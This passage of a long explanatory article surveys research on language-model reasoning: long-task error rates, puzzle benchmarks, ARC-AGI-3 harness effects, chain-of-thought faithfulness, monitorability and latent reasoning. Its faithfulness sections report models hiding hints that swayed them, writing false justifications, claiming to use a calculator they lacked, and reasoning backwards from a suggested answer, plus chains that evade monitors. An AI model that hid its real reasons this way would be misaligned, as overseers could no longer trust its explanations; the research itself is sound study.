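$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

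With p at 99.9% and k at 3, the vote picks a wrong step about once in a billion steps, so the whole million-step solution succeeds about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the chance of getting every step right would be almost zero. The required lead k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling the length of the task only slightly more than doubles the compute needed.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model that does not reason at length, and accepted a move once it led by three votes. They discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

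This shows that a system built from unreliable steps can complete a very long task, as long as something corrects the errors along the way. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task themselves to test execution alone. Voting also requires the right answer to be the most common one at every step.

On another puzzle, that condition fails. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces stand in a row with one empty space between the colours. The two colours have to swap sides by sliding into the space or jumping over a single piece of the other colour, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave GPT-5.2 the strategy, set it to low reasoning effort, and compared voting on single steps with a method of their own:

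| Pieces per colour | Moves | Voting on single steps | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

Random errors at a constant rate can't explain the third column, because they would make a puzzle with 255 moves easier than one with 288. Most steps had an error rate near zero, but at 15 pieces per colour GPT-5.2 got a few steps wrong more than half the time, and on those steps the vote chose the wrong move. Other models had high error rates on mostly different steps, so these steps are not hard in themselves.

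LEAD restores some of the context that splitting removes. When the votes on a step disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves, once from the current position and once from the previous one, and the software takes a new vote using the move for the disputed step from each answer. A wrong move may lead to a visible contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to revise it. LEAD can't help when all the first votes agree on a wrong move, because the software then accepts that move without requesting the longer answers.

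### The Illusion of Thinking

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple had made both puzzles well known a few months before the million-step experiment, in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They wanted problems they could make gradually harder without changing the rules. Besides the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, they used Blocks World, in which the model rearranges stacks of blocks, and River Crossing. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

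Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that answer without long reasoning, using puzzles of different sizes. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better with fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both scored zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were far below the limit of 64,000 tokens. Putting the solution method into the prompt did not help with the Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping. The researchers suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

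LeCun's formula predicts much of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. Each additional disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. A model that got 99.7% of its moves right would solve the puzzle 91% of the time with five disks, 46% with eight, 22% with nine and 5% with ten. Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden loss of ability, even though the error rate per move is constant.

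A constant error rate doesn't explain all of these failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. It was nearly perfect on the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, yet failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues think larger River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

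A rebuttal appeared within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing and makes three main objections:

- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases and counted them as failures.
- Long solutions take a lot of text. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, and models sometimes stopped early with a remark about keeping the answer short.
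- When asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

The first objection is right. The second explains less than it seems to, because most models failed before nine disks, where the list of moves would take only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models stop too soon. The third rests on only a few trials. It also tests something else, since the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have memorised.

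In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the first two objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. On the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time so that the output limit no longer mattered, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly.

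The Tower of Hanoi finding therefore holds for the models of mid-2025, as does the observation that they used less reasoning effort when they needed more. The River Crossing results for six or more pairs do not hold. Failing to carry out hundreds of moves is weak evidence about whether a model can work out what the moves should be, especially since GPT-4.1 mini could make a million moves one at a time.

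Newer models can handle harder problems, but they still have limits. GPT-5.2 needed LEAD to solve Checkers Jumping with 17 pieces per colour. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to nine puzzles and tests models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro. It describes the failure on the Tower of Hanoi as a sharp collapse once a solution is longer than the model can keep track of.

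### Changing familiar problems

Some failures have little to do with length. If a model has learned to recognise familiar problems rather than reason about them, even small changes to a problem should cause errors.

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem that requires combining the answers to many smaller ones. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. A GPT-3 model they trained on written-out multiplications was nearly perfect on the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. They concluded that the models were matching pieces of a calculation to pieces they had seen in training.

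For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned GSM8K problems into templates so they could change the names and numbers but keep the same solution steps. Accuracy varied between versions and tended to fall when the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy much more, by up to 65%. In one problem about a kiwi harvest, models subtracted five kiwis because the text mentioned that five were smaller than average.

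Those scores come from models two or more years old. Reruns of the same tests on 2026 models seem to be rare, so newer evidence has to come from similar tasks. GPT-5's sum of more than 2,000 numbers suggests that exact arithmetic is no longer a good example of something models can't do. Sensitivity to irrelevant details lasted longer, and still affected Claude models in the fruit-counting tests of 2025.

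Another much-cited failure was on Blocks World, where models before o1 did poorly. Their scores dropped almost to nothing when researchers disguised the puzzle by renaming its objects and actions. In 2024, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* treated this as some of the best evidence against general reasoning, although its author also pointed out that the renaming produced sentences a person could barely follow. o1-preview soon did much better on both versions, and the author added in a note that this should shift opinion significantly towards general reasoning.

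Outsiders can't be sure which problems are unfamiliar to a large commercial model, because they don't know what was in its training data. Zhao and colleagues avoided this difficulty in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) by training small transformers from scratch on simple transformations of letter strings. The models produced good chains of thought for problems like those in training. When a problem combined the transformations in a new way, was longer than usual or had a different format, they often produced fluent steps that led to a wrong answer. A little extra training on the new kind of problem fixed this, which suggests that the models had extended the range of patterns they could handle without learning a general rule.

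The experiment shows that a chain of thought can look like reasoning even when the model has no general method behind it. It is weaker evidence about large models, which train on far more varied text and have more opportunity, and more need, to learn rules that apply widely. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses the four puzzles from the Apple study and argues that what a model can learn also depends on three properties of the puzzle: how local the effects of a move are, how many moves are possible, and how fast solutions lengthen as the puzzle grows. In Blocks World, the worst-case solution grows in proportion to the number of blocks, while in the Tower of Hanoi it doubles with each added disk.

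### ARC-AGI: problems made to be new

The AI researcher François Chollet created the ARC-AGI tests to measure directly how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. He argued in 2024 that language models only match new problems against the many they have already seen, and that making them larger would not change this. Each task in the first two versions of the test shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. Version 2, which has harder rules, came out in March 2025. Reasoning models scored below 10% on it at first, but the best passed 50% before the end of the year.

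ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, released version 3 in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions they take. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and describes every game as solvable by people.

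According to ARC Prize's launch paper, no leading model scored above about 0.5%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize reported two top scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and from one turn to the next a model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations, so that the model can build on its earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra at different settings of reasoning effort:

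| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's 62.7% is the right score to compare with other models' scores, because those models were tested under the same conditions. The 99.9% measures what Astra can do with the memory its developer designed for it. News reports often compare the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the Standard harness. TNW corrected this comparison in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admitted that it had made the same mistake.

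With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in that harness than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. With no reasoning, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit probably comes from keeping a usable record of the game so far. The Standard harness also doesn't cleanly measure the effect of reasoning effort, since Astra did better there with no reasoning than with a little.

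Some of the earlier low scores therefore reflected poor memory more than an inability to learn. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a threefold improvement from preserving reasoning and compressing conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, but this vendor result needs independent confirmation.

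People remember earlier turns when they play the games, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to the conditions they play under. ARC Prize still thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should succeed with the Standard harness. It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. It calls Astra's results a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems.

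### Practice or general ability

A sceptic can accept all these scores and still doubt that models reason in a general way. Scores tend to start near zero when a new kind of test appears and rise after developers have had time to prepare. Version 3 has a public set of games, so any developer can study them and train on thousands of similar ones. OpenAI hasn't said what Astra trained on. Small games with clear goals suit reinforcement learning well, because a program can check whether the player has won. In the million-step experiment, people supplied the strategy and divided up the work. Checkers Jumping is perhaps the sceptic's best evidence, because GPT-5.2 had the full strategy in its prompt and still repeatedly got particular steps wrong. A system that had grasped the rule should be able to apply it equally well at every step.

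However, a model familiar with a type of game still doesn't know the rules of a particular game it has never played. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It could hardly have done this by trying moves at random. In the Standard harness, Astra recorded objects, rules and plans in its notes, using a shorthand it had made up for the game. This looks more like building a model of a new situation than recalling an old one.

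Defenders can also point out that people make slips in long, repetitive procedures and rely on paper or a computer to avoid them. A wrong move in a 255-move puzzle wouldn't show that a person can't reason. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) draws a similar contrast for models, between the collapse in the Apple study and the gold medals that reasoning models later won at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

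The sceptical argument that transformers can't solve new problems is now much weaker, but the sceptical case remains a plausible explanation of why their abilities are so uneven. The best evidence would come from testing models on a new kind of test before developers can train for it. The launch of version 3 should have provided this evidence, but memory and learning both affected the scores. ARC Prize now plans to report results from both harnesses, which would make it easier to separate these effects when it next introduces a new kind of test.

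## Whether the written steps show the real reasoning

A chain of thought looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. It is an accurate record only if the model used the text, so that different text could have led to a different answer, and if the text gives the real reasons for the answer. Researchers call this second property faithfulness.

Whether a chain of thought affects the answer is separate from whether it accurately explains the answer. A model might compute the answer to an easy question before it writes anything, then add an accurate explanation that it did not need. Or a user's remark might bias a model towards option B. The model then writes an argument for B that doesn't mention the remark, and the argument leads it to choose B. A reader of that argument would not learn that the remark had influenced the answer.

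### Cutting and corrupting the chain

To find out whether a model uses its text, researchers can change the text and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight multiple-choice tests. Its chains averaged four sentences. They tried four changes:

- They cut the chain off after each sentence and made the model answer at once.
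- They replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the whole chain with dots.
- They had a model reword the chain, in case the choice of words carried hidden information.

In one problem, 30% of people own a TV and 24% of those own at least four TVs. In the original chain, the model multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%, the right answer. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6% and picked a wrong option. Results varied widely across the tests. In the last two columns below, zero means the change never affected the answer, and higher numbers mean it affected the answer more often.

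| Test | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | Effect of cutting | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model nearly always gave the same answer on school science questions whatever the chain contained, but its algebra answers depended heavily on the text. On LogiQA, its answers also depended on the text, even though the text hardly improved accuracy. Replacing the steps with dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording them barely changed it, so the benefit on these tests came from what the steps said rather than from extra tokens or information hidden in the wording.

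A 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain of thought more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did on seven of the eight tests. Lanham and colleagues suspect that larger models can more often predict the answer without the chain. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) instead reports that larger models follow their steps more, so the effect of size is unsettled.

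Inserting mistakes into the written steps is a less reliable test for reasoning models because they often recheck their work. A model that corrects the mistake will keep its original answer, and the test will wrongly count it as having ignored the text.

### Planting a reason and looking for it in the text

Researchers rarely know why a model gave an answer, so they test whether its stated reasons are the real ones by adding an influence they know about. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A, according to TecnoAndroid. This pattern influenced the models' later answers, but in their chains of thought the models gave other explanations and did not mention it.

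Later experiments mostly plant a hint in the question. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the procedure:

1. Ask the model a question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Have a judge model check whether the chain mentions the hint.

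The best-known results come from Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested two reasoning models in April 2025. According to Exame (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in an average of 25% of the cases in which it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers without mentioning the hint, which is worse than an omission alone because it gives the reader a wrong explanation.

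*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models in a similar way but checked the chain and the final reply separately. When the chain acknowledged a misleading hint, the reply left it out 55.4% of the time. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had influenced the answer, neither the chain nor the reply acknowledged it. This last figure is far below the omission rates Chen and colleagues found, but the experiments used different models, so the results are hard to compare.

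### Incomplete or unfaithful

In a paper at the ACL conference in July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's internal computation is spread over a huge number of operations, so any short description of it must leave things out. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, finding that at least 80% of the chains failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer.

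They then tested the chains that had failed in other ways. Replacing the chain with "..." changed the answer for more than 20% of these chains in many settings, and for as many as 60% in one. In another test, they trained the model to forget a single step of the chain, then asked it for the answer without any chain. If the answer changed, the model had relied on something corresponding to that step. For one of the three models, at least half of the chains from each dataset that they could test this way passed.

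They also sampled many chains for each question and measured the chance that at least one of k chains mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, this chance reached almost 0.9 at k = 16 for one model and stayed below 0.5 for the other two. It hardly rose with k for less conspicuous hints, such as black squares marking an option. Even a model that scores almost 0.9 could still usually omit the hint from any single chain, because mentioning it in only 13% of chains would give 0.89 with 16 attempts.

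Their strongest evidence comes from measuring how much of a hint's effect passes through the text. Let x be the question and c the chain that the model writes for it. Let x_h be the question with the hint added, and c_h the chain that the model then writes. If p_h is the probability of the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)]$$

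The direct effect is the change in the model's answer when researchers add the hint but keep the chain it wrote without the hint. The indirect effect is the change when they leave out the hint but use the chain it wrote with the hint. Suppose the probability of the hinted answer is 10% with the old chain and no hint. If adding the hint raises it to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If using the new chain without the hint raises it to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points.

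With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all the datasets, even though the chains never mentioned the hint. This shows that the models used the text of the chains to reach their answers, rather than just adding it afterwards as an excuse. But if a professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided argument for B, that argument can also raise the probability of B when the hint is removed, and the reader still doesn't learn why the argument was one-sided.

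Zaman and Srivastava's judge model was also poor at spotting mentions of the hint. It found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. They repeated the first two comparisons on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and the results held.

### Evidence from inside a model

A more direct approach is to compare the text with the model's internal computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept such as "Texas" or "divide by 5". They traced which features led to an output, then suppressed those features in the real model to see whether the output changed as predicted. In three arithmetic problems, they found three different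 relationships between text and computation:

- To find √0.64, the model really did compute the square root of 64, as it wrote.
- When the model needed cos(23423), which it can't work out directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation, so it was probably guessing.
- When a user suggested that the final answer to a problem with the same cosine was 4, the model worked backwards. It was about to multiply the cosine by 5, so it wrote that the cosine was 0.8.

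In the last case, the text reads like a calculation that leads to 4, but the model started from the suggested answer of 4 and wrote steps to reach it. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model consistently wrote steps that led to the new one. In the square-root problem, a wrong suggestion did not change the result.

These cases show that all three patterns occur, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The method also doesn't show why the model attended to the hint.

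Chen, Plaat and van Stein took features from runs where a model wrote out its steps and inserted them into runs where it did not. This made the answer more probable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. Writing steps therefore seems to change the computation inside the larger model, but the result doesn't show that the steps describe that computation.

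### Which sentences change the answer

Many sentences in long chains make little difference. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences that matter in 20 chains by a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The chains averaged 144 sentences and covered ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

To measure how much each sentence in a chain of thought mattered, researchers had the model finish the chain 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they kept only the continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original. The more the final answers in these continuations differed from those in the first set, the more the sentence mattered.

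Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work mattered more than calculations. A simpler method, stopping the chain after each sentence and forcing an answer, had suggested that calculations mattered more. Both results make sense because the model needs the number a calculation supplies, but once it has chosen a plan, it will usually do that calculation anyway.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits each and gets 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Deciding to check the leading digit could change the model's answer, but rewriting the multiplication would not.

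### Text as working memory

Most hint tests use questions that a model can answer without writing anything. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models need the written steps more on harder tasks, because a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. Models learn from human language and so tend to use words with their ordinary meanings, which means people can usually read the intermediate results.

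This is compatible with the hint tests, because taking a professor's opinion into account needs so little computation that a model can do it in a single forward pass without writing anything about it. Korbak and colleagues accept that even on hard tasks, a chain may contain only part of the relevant reasoning. They distinguish a model that must write its reasoning down from one that only tends to, since further training could remove the tendency. The argument also weakens as models need fewer written steps.

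Many researchers now study monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect a particular behaviour from the chain, whether or not the chain explains everything. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains are typically easier to monitor. But *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found lower monitorability on harder tasks, which does not fit easily with a simple version of the working-memory argument. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) also reports cases in which a model needed the chain to reach its answer, but the chain did not reveal something that influenced the answer.

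Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, agree that the text stores intermediate results, but deny that this makes it an explanation of the model's reasoning. They compare the model to a person who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to a whiteboard each time. The words on the board let the person continue the task, but do not record the thinking done between words.

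Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that starts 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from the earlier ones:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}$$

The program needs the first five numbers to compute 42, but someone who saw only those numbers could not be sure how it did so. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would then write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would mislead anyone else reading the sequence without affecting the program's calculations.

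The architecture allows such private codes, but ordinary chains show little sign of them. Rewording made almost no difference to the model that Lanham and colleagues tested, and Levy and colleagues accept that pretraining may favour ordinary meanings. Levy and colleagues go too far when they say that the text is not a faithful explanation. It matched the computation in the √0.64 example, so "not reliably faithful" fits the evidence better.

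Stronger evidence supports the claim that the text is incomplete. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. Later positions can use such internal results through attention, though a reader can't see them in the text.

### Diagnosing errors and rewarding steps

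A wrong step in a chain may not have caused the wrong answer that follows it. To check, a developer can correct the step and have the model continue from there several times. If the answers don't improve, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in an earlier planning sentence or in something not written in the chain. Similarly, a valid chain with a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used that reasoning to reach the answer. CoT-Pass@K requires both the chain and the answer to be correct, so it can't prove this either.

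Reading a model's chain of thought can make a monitor miss more violations. In a British government simulation described by Exame, one OpenAI model monitored another and missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full chain. OpenAI has not explained why or said how many cases these figures cover. The result may be an exception, because *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors generally did better with the chain than with actions alone.

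Process reward models have a related weakness, because they score whether a step looks valid, not whether the model used it. On problems like those in AQuA, where answers depend on the steps, rewarding valid steps should improve the answers. If the answer is fixed before the model writes the steps, the reward may improve only the text. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding the chain directly could make it a less faithful guide to the model's decisions, though they think doing so might also teach models to reason more safely.

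Rewarding only the final answer avoids some of this pressure. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* argues that such training should favour chains whose thinking helps the model reach a good answer. But *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training a model to produce safe-looking outputs can make its chains look safe too, even when the chains themselves aren't rewarded. The effect varies between training set-ups, and *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* proposes a framework for predicting which rewards will cause it.

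### Training chains to be more informative

Several groups have tried to train models to write more informative chains. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a chain if a second model can use it to predict how the first would answer a changed version of the question. This training raised the accuracy of monitors by 35 percentage points when the changes involved planted cues, but it improved predictions by only two points for more general changes. The improvement also did not carry over from cues that favour an answer to cues that argue against one. These results suggest that the models mostly learned to mention one familiar kind of influence.

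More such work appeared in October 2026. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) develops three training methods based on how models respond to changes in the prompt. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) aims to improve even the least informative chains without reducing the model's other abilities. Its method gives the model no direct feedback from a monitor, because a model might learn to satisfy that monitor while leaving out what matters. The paper acknowledges that no training objective can rule this out.

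*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that training models to write shorter chains mostly reduced faithfulness but mostly preserved monitorability. Faithfulness fell mainly because the models' final outputs became less consistent, not because the chains lost information. In one example, a chain became about 70% shorter and was no harder to monitor.

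*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes training a model to end its forward passes early on tokens that are easy to predict. This would leave less room for hidden computation and should make the model write out more of its reasoning.

All these methods use the same text both to continue a calculation and to explain it, and Levy and colleagues point out that the best text for one purpose may not be the best for the other. The slight drop in coding scores from DeepSeek's language reward may be an example of this conflict.

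## Reasoning without written steps

Models do some multi-step computation that never appears in their text, which researchers call latent reasoning. Developers have good reasons to want more of it, because long chains of thought are slow and expensive, and a written token can carry very little information from one step to the next.

### How much a token can carry

The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 3 selects each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so each token conveys at most log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits. The model also has an internal vector of 8,192 numbers at each position. At 16 bits each, these numbers can hold 131,072 bits, about 7,700 times as many as a token.

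After the model picks a token, later positions can still use the vectors from earlier positions through attention. But each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced, so long serial reasoning still has to pass through the written tokens, as Korbak and colleagues point out.

Capacity is only an upper limit on useful information. The last bits of each number may be little more than rounding noise, and a stored value helps only if later layers have learned to read it. Text also carries less information than its capacity allows. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's recent models predict its main evaluation text with an average loss below 0.8. Assuming the loss is in nats, the usual unit, each token adds on average less than 1.2 bits that the model could not have predicted.

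Many calculations also need very little bandwidth. Each step of the five-cup problem has to pass on only one of 120 arrangements, or 6.9 bits, which fits into a token. A wider channel should matter more when a model has to keep several possibilities open at once. In *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), Zhu, Hao and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can find out whether a path connects two points of a directed network by holding all the points reached so far in one vector. It needs as many latent steps as the network's diameter, which is the length of the longest shortest path between any two points. The best known method with written steps needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of points.

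### What models can do in one pass

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, for example that one person is married to another and that the second was born in a certain city. With a chain of thought, the models could say where the first person's spouse was born. Without one, they did no better than chance when they had learned the two facts from separate documents, but they succeeded when both facts appeared in one document or in the prompt.

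One explanation is that the model looks up the spouse too late. If the spouse's name emerges after the layers that store the second fact, the model can no longer use those layers. Biran and colleagues tested this in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) by copying a vector from a later layer back to an earlier one and letting the model continue. In some settings, for more than half of the questions the model had failed, at least one such copy produced the correct answer. This is also an argument for letting a model use its layers twice.

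Facts learned in pretraining are easier to combine. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tested this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (2026). One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). The models had to answer at once:

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
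| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, every model was at or near chance.

Greenblatt had also measured no-CoT capability on math problems in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025). Without writing out any reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on problems that would take a typical AIME participant about 3.5 minutes. This time horizon had been doubling about every nine months. Greenblatt had no human timings, so he used Opus 4.5's estimates of how long each problem would take a person. If those estimates are all too high or too low by the same factor, the 3.5-minute figure is off by that factor, but the doubling time is unaffected.

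He also found that recent models can use filler tokens. When Opus 4.5 had to process a meaningless count ("1 2 3 …") before answering, its accuracy on fairly easy competition problems rose from 45% to 51%. Repeating the question several times helped just as much and was more reliable for weaker models. Very long filler often lowered accuracy. The earliest model to benefit measurably was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024. According to the theory, filler adds width rather than depth, so these models must have learned to spread part of a calculation over the extra positions. Repetition may also help because every word in the second copy can draw on the complete problem. On the first reading, the mask prevents early words from drawing on later ones.

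In November 2026 OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* According to Inc. Russia, the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. It uses no-CoT capability (how well a model reasons without written steps) and controllability (how far a model can shape its own chain of thought) as proxies for monitorability. Lower perplexity in the base model and some changes to the architecture improved no-CoT reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability.

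Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. OpenAI gives its logarithm as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. GPT-3.5 was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, GPT-4 among 2.5, and the recent models among 2.2 or fewer. If better prediction improves no-CoT reasoning, ordinary progress in pretraining will let models do more reasoning without writing it down, even if the architecture stays the same. The study calls its two measures imperfect proxies but still concludes that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

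### Training away the written steps

A model can learn to answer without writing out steps it once needed. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained a model to write out its working. They then removed the working a few tokens at a time, starting from the beginning, and continued training after each removal until only the question and answer were left.

With this method, GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers, multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. Ordinary training on questions and answers failed beyond four digits. The result is consistent with the limits on a single pass, because multiplication is in TC0 and so doesn't require a long series of dependent steps. The gradual schedule let training find weights that direct training misses.

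The same method got Mistral 7B to just over 50% on GSM8K with no written steps, compared with 68% when it wrote them. This training makes the existing layers do more of the calculation but doesn't add layers, so it can't help when a problem needs more dependent steps than those layers can perform.

### Feeding internal states back as inputs

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", adds serial depth by skipping the token. Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced it in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). Let $h_{t-1}$ be the top layer's vector at the previous position and $u_t$ the vector that enters the bottom layer at the next one. An ordinary model samples a token $x_t$ and looks up its vector $E(x_t)$, while Coconut passes the internal vector straight back:

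$$\text{ordinary: } x_t \sim \text{softmax}(W h_{t-1}),\quad u_t = E(x_t) \qquad\qquad \text{Coconut: } u_t = h_{t-1}$$

A marker switches the model into this mode and another switches it back to text for the answer. The training resembles Deng's. The model starts with full written solutions, and at each stage latent steps replace one more written step at the beginning. Hao and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2, using GSM8K and a set of artificial logic problems called ProsQA, in which the model has to find a path through a network of invented categories:

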